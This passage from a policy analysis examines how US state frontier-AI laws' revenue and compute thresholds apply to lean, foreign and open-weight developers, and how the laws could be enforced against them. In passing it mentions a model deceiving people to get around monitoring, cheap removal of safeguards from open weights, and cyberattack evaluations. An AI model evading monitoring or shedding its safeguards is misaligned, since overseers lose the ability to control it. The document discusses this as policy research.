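OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Press reports put the company's 2022 revenue in the tens of millions of dollars, far below $500 million. But Maldonado notes that no model on the market had crossed 10^26 when the Biden administration chose that figure in 2023, so GPT-4 was also below the compute threshold. OpenAI would therefore not have owed even the lighter duties, and removing the revenue test would have made no difference.

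The case is still evidence against the idea that developers with low revenue have weak models. GPT-4 was the strongest publicly available model when it came out, and OpenAI had hardly any revenue. If a legislature in 2022 had set its compute threshold just below GPT-4's level and kept the $500 million revenue test, OpenAI would have been in the lighter tier.

**Anthropic in 2025.** Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares on the stock market. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). A test based on the previous calendar year's revenue would have used $386 million throughout 2025, so Anthropic would have stayed out of the heavier tier until January 1, 2026.

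Anthropic in 2024 shows that a company with low revenue can still have ample resources. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) gives its operating loss that year as $2.98 billion. Together with its revenue, this means it spent about $3.4 billion on operations, nearly seven times the revenue threshold. A company with that budget can afford to write a safety framework, and Anthropic had already published one voluntarily in 2023.

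It is less clear whether Anthropic would have met the compute test in 2025. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, October 2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and that other major labs would probably cross it soon. If Anthropic began a training run above 10^26 operations during 2025, the revenue test alone would have kept it in the lighter tier for the rest of the year. Otherwise, both tests would have exempted it.

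The affiliate rule would probably not have changed this. Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's largest shareholders, and either company's revenue would put Anthropic far over the threshold. But their revenue counts only if they control Anthropic. Anthropic says an independent body elects most of its board, and it expects its founders and that body to keep control after the share sale.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. Maldonado identifies it as the first model to pass 10^26 operations, so xAI would have been a frontier developer. Press estimates put xAI's own sales at around $100 million a year at the end of 2024. As critics of the revenue test warn, xAI, judged as a separate company, would have been exempt from the heavier duties even though it had released the most compute-intensive model to date.

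The affiliate rule probably reverses that result. In February 2025 Musk also controlled the social network X and the rocket company SpaceX. If he controlled xAI too, the law would have added the three companies' revenue together because they shared a controlling owner. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Inside SpaceX's IPO filing* (2026) gives SpaceX's 2025 revenue as $18.7 billion, up 33 percent, which implies about $14 billion for 2024. That total includes the AI business that SpaceX later bought, but most of it came from rockets and satellite internet, which would have earned many times $500 million.

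xAI could have argued that it had many outside investors and that the statute does not define control. That argument became weaker in March 2025, when xAI absorbed X, and pointless in February 2026, when SpaceX bought the combined company. Social Media Today's *SpaceX filing provides insight into X, Grok and xAI* (2026) describes both deals. xAI reported $3.2 billion in revenue for 2025, including X's, so it would now pass the revenue test even without SpaceX.

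The affiliate rule works well here only because of who owned the lab. A founder with no other large business could have trained the same model with the same investors' money and stayed in the lighter tier. None of the three neolabs in the table belongs to a larger group. Nvidia has invested in Safe Superintelligence and Reflection, but $5 billion in a company worth $32 billion buys a stake of about 16 percent at most, which would not normally give it control.

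### The calendar-year delay

Anthropic's jump from $386 million to $4.59 billion also shows how a fast-growing lab can outrun a test based on last year's sales.

Suppose a lab that has trained a model above 10^26 operations earns $300 million in 2027. In January 2028 it sells $50 million, and its sales then grow by 30 percent a month:

- By the end of May 2028 it has earned about $450 million that year.
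- In June it passes $500 million.
- In December it earns about $900 million in that one month, which the press would report as nearly $11 billion in annualized revenue.
- Its total for 2028 is about $3.7 billion.

The lab stays in the lighter tier until January 1, 2029, because throughout 2028 the test uses its 2027 revenue of $300 million. It passes the threshold about six months before the duties apply. The delay is longer for labs whose sales grow faster. It would be 11 months for a lab that reached $500 million by the end of January and a few weeks for one that reached it in December.

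Anthropic is nearly a real example of this delay. It earned $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025, so it had passed $500 million for the year by the end of June. It earned another $3.4 billion before January 1, 2026, when a test like California's would have moved it into the higher tier. It avoided no duties in that time, because California's law only took effect that day.

The delay also makes press figures misleading. Anthropic has said that its annualized revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025. A reader could reasonably have concluded that it was well over a $500 million threshold, but its revenue for the year used to determine coverage was $386 million. Outsiders could not check this until Anthropic published its accounts almost two years later.

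The gap lasts less than a year after a lab's revenue passes $500 million, and it results from letting developers know their tier each January. A test based on revenue from the latest 12 months would shorten the gap but could move a company into the heavier tier in the middle of a training run. A lab that sells nothing would not reach the threshold under either test.

### Must these labs soon sell or be bought?

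Defenders of the revenue test can reply that this problem is temporary. They could argue that training runs cost so much that a lab must soon find customers or sell itself to a company that has them, and that the test will cover it either way. The affiliate rule supports the point about acquisition, because a buyer's revenue counts once it takes control of the lab.

Reflection's reported payments to SpaceX come to $1.8 billion a year, more than three times the revenue threshold. It has signed compute contracts worth over $7 billion and raised about $4.7 billion, so it needs at least $2.3 billion more by the end of 2029, not counting salaries. But it can raise that money from investors without moving closer to the revenue threshold. Investors have been willing to fund it so far, and its reported valuation rose from $8 billion to a discussed $25 billion in about a year.

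Publishing weights may also slow sales. Reflection released Beam under a license that lets other companies run it for free on their own computers.

Anthropic, the best example of a lab that did find customers, was founded in 2021 and first earned more than $500 million in a year in 2025. If Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, followed the same schedule, it would first earn that much in 2028 and enter the heavier tier in January 2029. It might find customers sooner, since the AI market is now much larger than the one Anthropic entered. Exame reports that Safe Superintelligence promises no release in the short term, although Globes suggested a month later that it might be about to unveil a product.

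There is less evidence on buyouts. SpaceX's purchase of xAI fits the reply only loosely, since Musk already controlled both companies and the affiliate rule probably covered xAI from the start. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of Inflection AI's three co-founders and most of its staff, less than a year after Inflection had raised $1.3 billion. The researchers moved to a company with ample revenue, but Microsoft did not buy the lab. Something similar is partly happening at Thinking Machines, which lost two co-founders to OpenAI in January and other staff to Meta. Thinking Machines, Reflection and Safe Superintelligence all still remain independent, and higher valuations make them more expensive to buy.

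The reply is therefore probably right about most labs in the long run, and some will run out of money. It is weaker as a defense of the exemption, because a lab could cross the compute line several years before it has customers or a buyer. Safe Superintelligence expects its tenfold increase in compute by July 2027. Even if it released a product that month and earned billions of dollars by December, the revenue test would keep it out of the heavier tier until January 1, 2028.

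## How close to the frontier can a developer get on a small budget?

A developer with about a tenth of a leading lab's computing power can match the best models of roughly four to seven months earlier. According to published estimates, most of the lean developers that have done this trained their models with well under 10^26 operations, so the compute test exempts them regardless of their revenue. These developers include Thinking Machines and Reflection, but the best known are Chinese companies that publish their models' weights, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI).

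### What DeepSeek's $6 million paid for

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model for less than $6 million. It calculated this figure by multiplying the chip-hours of the final training run by an assumed rental price, and it noted that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Many people still took it as the full cost of a near-frontier model. If Appenzeller and Perault are right that as much as 90 percent of a model's cost comes before the final run, V3 could have cost close to $60 million.

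Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) write in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that V3 also gained much of its ability by learning from R1, a stronger DeepSeek model whose development costs DeepSeek did not report. DeepSeek built the R1 released in January 2025 on top of V3, so V3 must have learned from an earlier version. That does not affect their main point that a narrow method of counting can make a capable model look far cheaper than it was.

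The state laws count compute almost as narrowly, since their list of what counts mentions neither experiments nor the training of a teacher model. According to Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), most of the compute that AI labs buy goes to experiments. A developer could therefore use more than 10^26 operations in a year without training a model above the threshold.

### Five routes to cheaper capability

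**Better algorithms** reduce the number of operations needed for a given result. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model that has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. A model that used all 1.6 trillion parameters for every token would have needed about 3.2 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. It would probably also have been more capable, so the comparison overstates the saving.

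Moonshot claims a similar kind of gain. Its Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896 experts at a time, and Moonshot AI's own paper, *Kimi K3*, credits this and other changes with about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2, released a year earlier. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, told the World Economic Forum that a lack of compute had forced the company to focus on efficiency (Fortune, 2026).

A better algorithm helps a lean developer catch up only if the leaders don't use it too. Epoch AI doubts that lean labs innovate faster, since the leaders can afford more experiments and higher salaries, and some methods save more as training runs grow. Lean labs can also copy the leaders' ideas. Within seven months of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, and before DeepMind had published the details, a small academic team built RoseTTAFold, which also predicts the shapes of proteins. Epoch estimates that the team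 used about half as much compute as DeepMind, but its model scored 80.3 percent on a standard test, compared with 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2. The leaders can also copy lean labs, especially when those labs publish their models.

**Distillation** moves part of the cost to a different model. In its strict form, the developer trains a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. DeepSeek used this method inside V4. It first trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then had a single model write answers and compared its probabilities with the specialists' at each step. Training reduced a quantity called the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence:

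D = Σ p_student × log(p_student / p_teacher)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens and is large when the student favors tokens that the teacher gives a low probability.

This form usually requires access to the teacher's internals, which a developer has for its own models and for open-weight ones. A developer that copies a rival's closed model normally sees only the text it produces, and trains on that. Training on text alone still takes little data. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to pass R1's skills to smaller models. At $15 per million tokens, the price Fortune gives for Kimi K3's output, that much text would cost $60,000. A model of V4-Pro's size could train on it with about 1.2 × 10^21 operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

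Epoch concludes that distillation, or copying a stronger model, probably shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it. It found that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and by more than a hundredfold on MATH, a set of competition problems. Because gains that vary so much are hard to generalize, Epoch also looked at broader abilities. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its developers' method.

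**Building on open weights** lets a developer skip pre-training. The coding software company Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its coding agent Composer 2, according to Fortune. If Cursor started from published weights, Kimi's developer, Moonshot, had already paid for the largest part of the training, and that computation arguably does not count toward Cursor's own total in California. Including it might not put Cursor over the state's compute threshold anyway, because Epoch AI estimates that the Kimi models released up to January 2026 each took less than 6 × 10^24 operations to train.

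**Reinforcement learning on a smaller base model** counts toward the compute total under the laws, but it can raise capability a great deal for the compute it uses. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, V3 scored 133 and the May 2025 version of R1 scored 142. That nine-point gain is larger than the seven points between GPT-4 and V3, yet estimated compute rose by only about a fifth, from 3.3 × 10^24 to 4.0 × 10^24 operations. Some of the gain came from R1 working through problems at length before it answers, which uses compute that the laws do not count.

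The statutes do not specify whether compute used to train specialist models counts toward the final model's total. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to each of its specialists and then trained the final model to imitate them. The specialists share a base model with the final one but are separate models, so a developer could argue that the compute used on them does not count.

A model can solve harder problems if it writes out long chains of reasoning before answering, and the extra compute this uses doesn't add to the training count. Pre-training DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations by the same rule of thumb, a fortieth of the threshold. DeepSeek reports that the model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tests when allowed to reason at length. It remained weaker on factual knowledge and on the hardest multi-step tasks.

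Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, saw this as a threat to any law that relies on training compute. He wrote in January 2025, when reports suggested that larger pre-training runs were bringing smaller gains. Developers still make larger runs. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, took about three times as much pre-training compute as V3. His argument about answering time has held up better. Users who want a lot of reasoning must pay for it on every task, but the price can be low. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on V4-Pro would cost $1.19 at DeepSeek's prices.

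### How much compute did the strongest lean models take?

Epoch's estimates cover most of the main open-weight models up to early 2026. The table also includes two closed models for comparison and the V4-Pro calculation above.

| Model | Release | Estimated training operations | Share of 10^26 | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 4% | 142 |
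| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 4% | 146 |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 4% | 145 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 6% | 148 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Spring 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24, pre-training only | 10% | Not in these figures |
| Grok 4 (xAI, closed) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26, speculative | 500% | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25, speculative | 66% | 150 |

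Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 have nearly the same score, although by these estimates xAI used about 86 times as much compute. xAI is a frontier developer under the state laws, and Moonshot would not be one based on K2.5. The comparison favors Moonshot, which had six more months to learn from others, and Epoch thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. Still, models with similar measured ability can fall on opposite sides of the compute threshold.

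Epoch gives no compute estimates for some newer models, including Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is larger than any model in the table whose number of active parameters is known. It uses 104 billion parameters per token, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. If Moonshot trained it on 33 to 45 trillion tokens, the range spanned by DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Thinking Machines' Inkling, pre-training took between 2.1 × 10^25 and 2.8 × 10^25 operations. Pre-training alone would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. K3 could still have crossed it if Moonshot used several times as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, but outsiders cannot check this.

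### How long until a 10^26 capability takes 10^25?

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 / g^t operations after t years. This equals 10^25 when g^t = 10, so t = 1 / log10(g). This time depends heavily on g, and the available evidence supports quite different values of g.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the figure comes from | Time for a tenfold fall |
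|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | Reason Foundation's figure of a doubling every 16 months | 4.4 years |
| 2.5 times | Moonshot's claim for Kimi K3 over Kimi K2 | 2.5 years |
| 2.8 times | DeepSeek-V3 matching GPT-4 | 2.2 years |

The last rate is calculated from Epoch's estimates. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations and scored 126 when it came out in March 2023. V3 took less than a sixth as much compute 21 months later and scored seven points higher. Because V3 outscored GPT-4, the rate understates the total saving. But it also includes whatever V3 gained from its teacher, so it does not isolate the saving from better algorithms.

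Recent models have caught up much faster than any of these rates imply. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after its release, with about one-eleventh of the estimated compute. At 2.8 times a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of only about 1.6 in that time. The remaining factor of seven may exist because Epoch's rough estimate for GPT-5 is too high, OpenAI used its compute less efficiently, or Moonshot learned from stronger models or tuned K2.5 to public benchmarks. Extrapolating an elevenfold gain every six months would be a mistake.

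A lawmaker therefore needs two estimates. Algorithmic progress alone appears to take two to four and a half years to bring a capability that requires 10^26 operations to train within reach of a tenth of that compute. A developer that can also learn from the leaders may match the same benchmark scores with a tenth of the compute within about a year. The second estimate matters more for coverage, because a lean developer that can use the leaders' discoveries does not have to wait for algorithms to improve.

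### How far behind are they?

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day from January 1 to May 28, its researchers identified the strongest open-weight model available and the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient because an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of resampled data sets. When the researchers required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

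DeepSeek gives a similar estimate for its own V4-Pro, three to six months behind the leading closed models on reasoning tests. Both estimates rest largely on public benchmarks, which developers can optimize for. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The private tests may overstate the gap, since outside companies often host the open models during testing and may run them in a degraded form.

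Cyberattack skills are more relevant to these laws than general benchmark scores, because the statutes list cyberattacks among the catastrophic risks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that these models were four to seven months behind. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short security tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February.

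The lag was longer on a simulated attack against a company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro fell short of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest closed models at cyberattacks even when it came out.

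AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. It is not clear that it has kept narrowing. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, by then the strongest open-weight model on its cyber index, was six to seven months behind (*Open-weight models*). The two groups use different tests, so their figures do not form a trend.

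Commercial use also suggests that these models have become more useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding and multi-step tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow rapidly. They exaggerate about R1 if they mean this literally, but demand for the newer models is evidence that those models' scores don't come only from test preparation.

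### Why a lower revenue threshold would miss them

On these estimates, none of the open-weight models in the table meets the compute test. Cutting the revenue threshold from $500 million to $100 million, or removing it entirely, would therefore not bring their developers into the heavier tier on the basis of these models. The compute test would exempt the Chinese companies even if a state could enforce its law against them.

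Alibaba is the clearest example of a developer that meets the revenue threshold but may still escape coverage because its models use too little compute. The Chinese e-commerce group earns far more than $500 million a year, and its revenue would be counted together with its AI unit's. Epoch roughly estimates that training Qwen3-Max took 1.5 × 10^25 operations, about a seventh of the compute threshold. If Alibaba has trained nothing much larger, it owes no duties as a frontier developer.

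Lean developers are not always small or poor. Epoch notes that MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. For companies like these, a test of total spending would give a higher figure than a test of the compute used to train one model. But a law that required developers to meet both the spending test and the present compute test would still miss them.

### Reasons to expect lean developers to stay behind

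Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that OpenAI outspent them by even more. Tang Jie, whom Epoch describes as Z.ai's chief executive, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Epoch thinks the gap has changed little so far, but expects that American data centers and export controls on advanced chips could widen it in the next few years. If the leading developers also use their best models to speed up their own research, they could pull further ahead even if the compute gap stays the same.

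Distillation requires access to a stronger model. If a lab keeps its best model for internal use, or sells it only to selected customers, rivals cannot distill from it directly. Distillation also works less well as the student model gets smaller. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 62.1 percent on GPQA, against R1's 71.5 percent, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 33.8 percent. According to Epoch, a developer cannot get broad reasoning ability from distillation alone and will probably need its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

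Kimi K3 is a good test of how much a high general score proves. It came fourth of 580 models on an index compiled by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, with 57.1 points against 59.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, as codepointer reports. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), that found a much larger gap on cyberattacks:

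- On 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, K3 averaged 32.2 percent and the leading US models 76.2 percent. The US models gained full control of the target in 20 cases and K3 in none.
- On the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the difference. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a model trained on those outputs would see few answers to such requests and would gain general skill without the most dangerous abilities. This fits the scores, but the accusation is unproven, and nobody outside Moonshot knows what data K3 was trained on. GLM-5.2 has a similar shortfall.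 CAISI judged that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models.

If the explanation is right, the compute test does less harm than general benchmarks suggest, because models that reach high scores through copying may lack the skills that the laws are meant to guard against. The protection is only partial, since K3 completed the network attack once, which shows that it has some of the ability. A model that trails the best one is also not necessarily safe. A model seven months behind today's leaders may be more capable than anything on the market when California set its threshold.

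As the leaders spend more, a lean developer that wants to stay a few months behind must train larger models too. DeepSeek's pre-training compute rose from about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for V3 to about 9.7 × 10^24 for V4-Pro in roughly 16 months. If that growth rate continued, DeepSeek would cross 10^26 in early 2029. Two models from one company are weak evidence for a forecast, and a large reinforcement learning run could make this happen sooner. But once lean developers pass the compute threshold, those with low sales will be exempt from the heavier duties only because of the revenue test.

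## Do these thresholds reach foreign and open-weight developers?

Some foreign AI developers belong to companies with tens of billions of dollars in yearly sales, while others earned almost nothing until 2026. Revenue matters under the state laws only for a developer that also passes the compute test, and according to published estimates, none of the main Chinese open-weight models took 10^26 operations to train. If a foreign developer passes both tests, a state still has to enforce its law against a company in Beijing or Paris.

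### Foreign developers on both sides of $500 million

The revenue test counts a whole group's sales, wherever it makes them, so four large Chinese technology companies easily exceed the threshold. Alibaba earns most of its money from e-commerce, Tencent from video games and messaging, and ByteDance from advertising on its video apps. Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, is the smallest of the four, and its 2024 sales of about $50 billion were a hundred times the threshold. Each would be a large frontier developer as soon as it began training a model above the compute threshold.

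The independent Chinese startups were below the threshold in 2025, and their revenue that year determines their tier throughout 2026. DeepSeek earned about $70.7 million in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* (2026). That implies 2025 revenue of about $7 million.

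Moonshot's annualized revenue then reached $200 million in April 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). It rose from $300 million in June to more than $1 billion in August, after the release of Kimi K3, and the company expects it to reach $2 billion by the end of the year (NDTV Profit's *China AI Star Moonshot Eyes $2 Billion Annualized Sales In 2026* (2026)). If each figure is one month's sales multiplied by twelve, Moonshot took in about $25 million in June and $83 million in August. Its total for 2026 would be a little over $500 million if sales stopped growing after August, and more than $700 million if it meets its forecast.

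The same method gives rough totals for its rivals. The August figures below come from NDTV Profit, and DeepSeek's comes from The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*.

| Developer | Latest annualized revenue | 2026 total if monthly sales stopped growing |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | $1.6 billion (August) | More than $700 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over $1 billion (August) | A little over $500 million |
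| MiniMax | $800 million (August) | $333 million from August to December, plus an unknown amount before |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion (September) | About $440 million |

These totals are probably too high, because annualized figures can far exceed booked sales. An earlier report put DeepSeek's annualized revenue at $400 million to $500 million, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek's first seven-month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan, report says* (2026). But its revenue from January to July averaged about $10 million a month, or $121 million a year. Still, Z.ai will probably pass the revenue test on January 1, 2027, and Moonshot may too. From then on, the compute test may be what keeps them out of the heavier tier.

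DeepSeek's tier could depend on its owner's other business. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, which financed DeepSeek in its early years. If he controls both, the affiliate rule adds the fund's revenue to DeepSeek's. As an illustration, a fund that manages $8 billion and charges 1 percent a year plus a fifth of its profits would collect $560 million in a year with a 30 percent gain. DeepSeek might therefore pass the revenue threshold without selling much AI.

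DeepSeek's outside investors matter less. Tencent is among the largest, but the investors put their money into a partnership that Liang manages and have no votes, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). Tencent therefore has no obvious control over DeepSeek, and Tencent's revenue would not count. China's state AI fund, an exception, kept voting rights, but a minority stake would not normally give it control.

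Mistral, the leading French developer, had annualized revenue of roughly $400 million in early 2026, according to press reports. That implies its 2025 revenue was below the threshold and its 2026 revenue could be above or below it.

Some government-funded laboratories have little or nothing to sell. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute publishes the weights of its Falcon models, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory also publishes models. The institute trained Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters, on 3.5 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, or about 4 percent of the compute threshold.

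If such a laboratory trained a much larger model, its legal position would be unclear. New York and Illinois cover only nongovernmental bodies, while California's act does not define "person". A court might treat a state-owned laboratory as an ordinary company. The affiliate rule could then count the sales of other companies controlled by the same government, such as Abu Dhabi's national oil company. In that case, a laboratory with no products would easily exceed the revenue threshold.

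### What the statutes require of a foreign developer

California's act contains no clause about location. Its phrase "a person who has trained" a frontier model covers a company that trained a model above 10^26 operations in Beijing as well as one that did so in San Francisco. Courts usually presume that a state legislature means to govern conduct connected with its own state, so California would need to show some link, most obviously deployment. A developer that sells a subscription to a Californian has deployed its model in the state, and one that lets a Californian download the weights arguably has too.

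New York's law covers models "operating" in the state as well as those developed or deployed there. The word "operating" could matter for open-weight models. If a New York company downloaded a Chinese model above the compute threshold and ran it on its own servers, the model would be operating in the state and the act would apply to it, even if the Chinese developer sold nothing there. Most of the act's duties, however, would fall on the developer.

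From 2027, a large frontier developer may not build, release or run a frontier model in New York or Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs. The Illinois General Assembly's text sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day a company operates without a statement.

A law-firm analysis on Mondaq (2026) concludes that the laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, "effectively, any major frontier developer in the world". This reading fits New York's text best. In California and Illinois it requires treating access as deployment, which is plausible but which no court has confirmed. It also assumes that the developer has crossed the compute threshold. New Yorkers can use DeepSeek's V4-Pro today, but if DeepSeek trained it with a tenth of the threshold compute, New York's law places no obligations on the company for that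 model.

A foreign developer could challenge the laws under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a limit on state laws that burden interstate or foreign commerce. Courts infer this limit from the US Constitution, which gives Congress power over such commerce. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that New York's location clause could help the act survive a challenge, and notes that California's law has no such clause. Courts also tend to examine state interference with foreign trade more strictly than interference with trade between states, which gives a Chinese or French company an argument that an American one lacks.

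New York removed one way its act could have covered these developers when it amended the act. MultiState reports that the original version covered distilled models and the final version does not. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of secretly sending its users' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Moonshot's own, and believes Moonshot also trained on those answers. The original act might have covered Kimi K3, despite its lower training compute, if the state could prove that Moonshot had distilled it from Claude. That would be difficult to prove because Moonshot holds the evidence about K3's training data.

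### Could a state enforce its law abroad?

A state attorney general who sued a foreign developer would first need a court with power over the company. American courts generally require a foreign company to have deliberately done business in the state. Selling Kimi subscriptions to Californians would probably be enough. Posting free weights on a public website is a weaker connection, so a developer that only publishes weights would be harder to sue than one that also sells access.

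The state must then formally deliver the lawsuit, a step called service of process. China belongs to the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on delivering court papers abroad, but objects to delivery by mail. The papers have to go through a Chinese government office, which can take many months and can refuse a request it considers harmful to China's sovereignty or security. The treaty also covers only civil and commercial matters, and the office might decide that a state's claim for a penalty is neither.

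If the state won, it would need to find assets in the United States to collect the penalty. Courts in most countries, including American ones, do not enforce another government's fines, so a Chinese court would be unlikely to collect one for California. Alibaba runs data centers in the United States, and Tencent owns Riot Games, a video-game company in Los Angeles. A court could seize a parent company's shares in an American subsidiary. A startup with no American office or subsidiary would have no such assets to seize.

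Moonshot may soon have money in the United States anyway. Its license for Kimi K3 requires companies that host the model commercially to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. NDTV Profit reports that Moonshot is in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over a 30 percent share of revenue. If they sign, three American companies will regularly owe Moonshot money, and a court could order them to pay some of it to the state. Foreign developers thus become easier to reach as they earn more from American customers.

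The penalties would still be small for a company with $1 billion in sales. The Illinois filing penalty, for example, comes to $365,000 a year. A foreign developer that ignored the laws would risk more from American business customers, who may not want a supplier that openly violates state law.

By late November 2026, there was no public sign that any foreign developer had published a framework to comply with SB 53, or that California had sued one. This is only weak evidence that foreign developers would refuse to comply, because none is known to have passed both tests. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. American companies have responded more visibly. According to Mondaq, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to fit all three laws on the same day that the Illinois House passed its bill.

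The foreign developers Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) were among the 16 companies that signed commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, including a promise to publish a safety framework. Those commitments are voluntary, so a state attorney general cannot enforce them.

### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

A company that keeps its weights private can switch its model off. *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (Hogue-Spears, 2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days. The paper contrasts hosted models with published weights, which no one can recall. If Anthropic had published the weights on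 June 9, it could not have taken back copies people had already downloaded.

Several duties in the state laws assume that the developer still controls its model:

- **Security.** A large developer's framework must explain how it protects "unreleased model weights". The duty does not extend to weights that the developer has published.
- **Theft.** Unauthorized access to weights counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. Downloading weights that the developer offers to everyone is authorized.
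- **Deception.** A model that deceives people to get around monitoring triggers a report only if it deceives its own developer. If a hospital runs a downloaded copy that deceives the hospital's staff, this part of the definition does not apply.
- **Reporting.** A developer cannot see how strangers use their copies, so it may never learn of an incident that it would have to report.

A developer would still have to report an incident it heard about if a downloaded copy of its model had contributed to mass casualties, or had escaped control and injured someone.

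The duties that work best for open weights, such as assessing catastrophic risk, apply before release. They matter more for an open model because the developer cannot undo the release. But a frontier developer in the lighter tier owes none of them. An American startup such as Reflection could publish a model above the compute threshold without assessing whether it helps users build weapons. A state could easily sue such a company, but these laws would not give it a duty to enforce.

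### Who is responsible for modified copies?

Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it, and removing its safeguards takes far less compute than training the model. The state laws require a new transparency report when a frontier developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but they do not specify what happens when someone else makes the changes.

Before SB 53 passed, Out of Control warned that the original developer might have to answer for changes made by unaffiliated parties, even though it may not know about them and the person who made them may be anonymous. The newsletter proposed one sentence clarifying that such changes create no new duties for the original developer. AGORA's copy of the enacted text has no such sentence. Still, the more natural reading is that the original developer has no duties for a version that a stranger made and distributed.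 The report is due from a developer that is deploying a model, and the original developer is not deploying that version.

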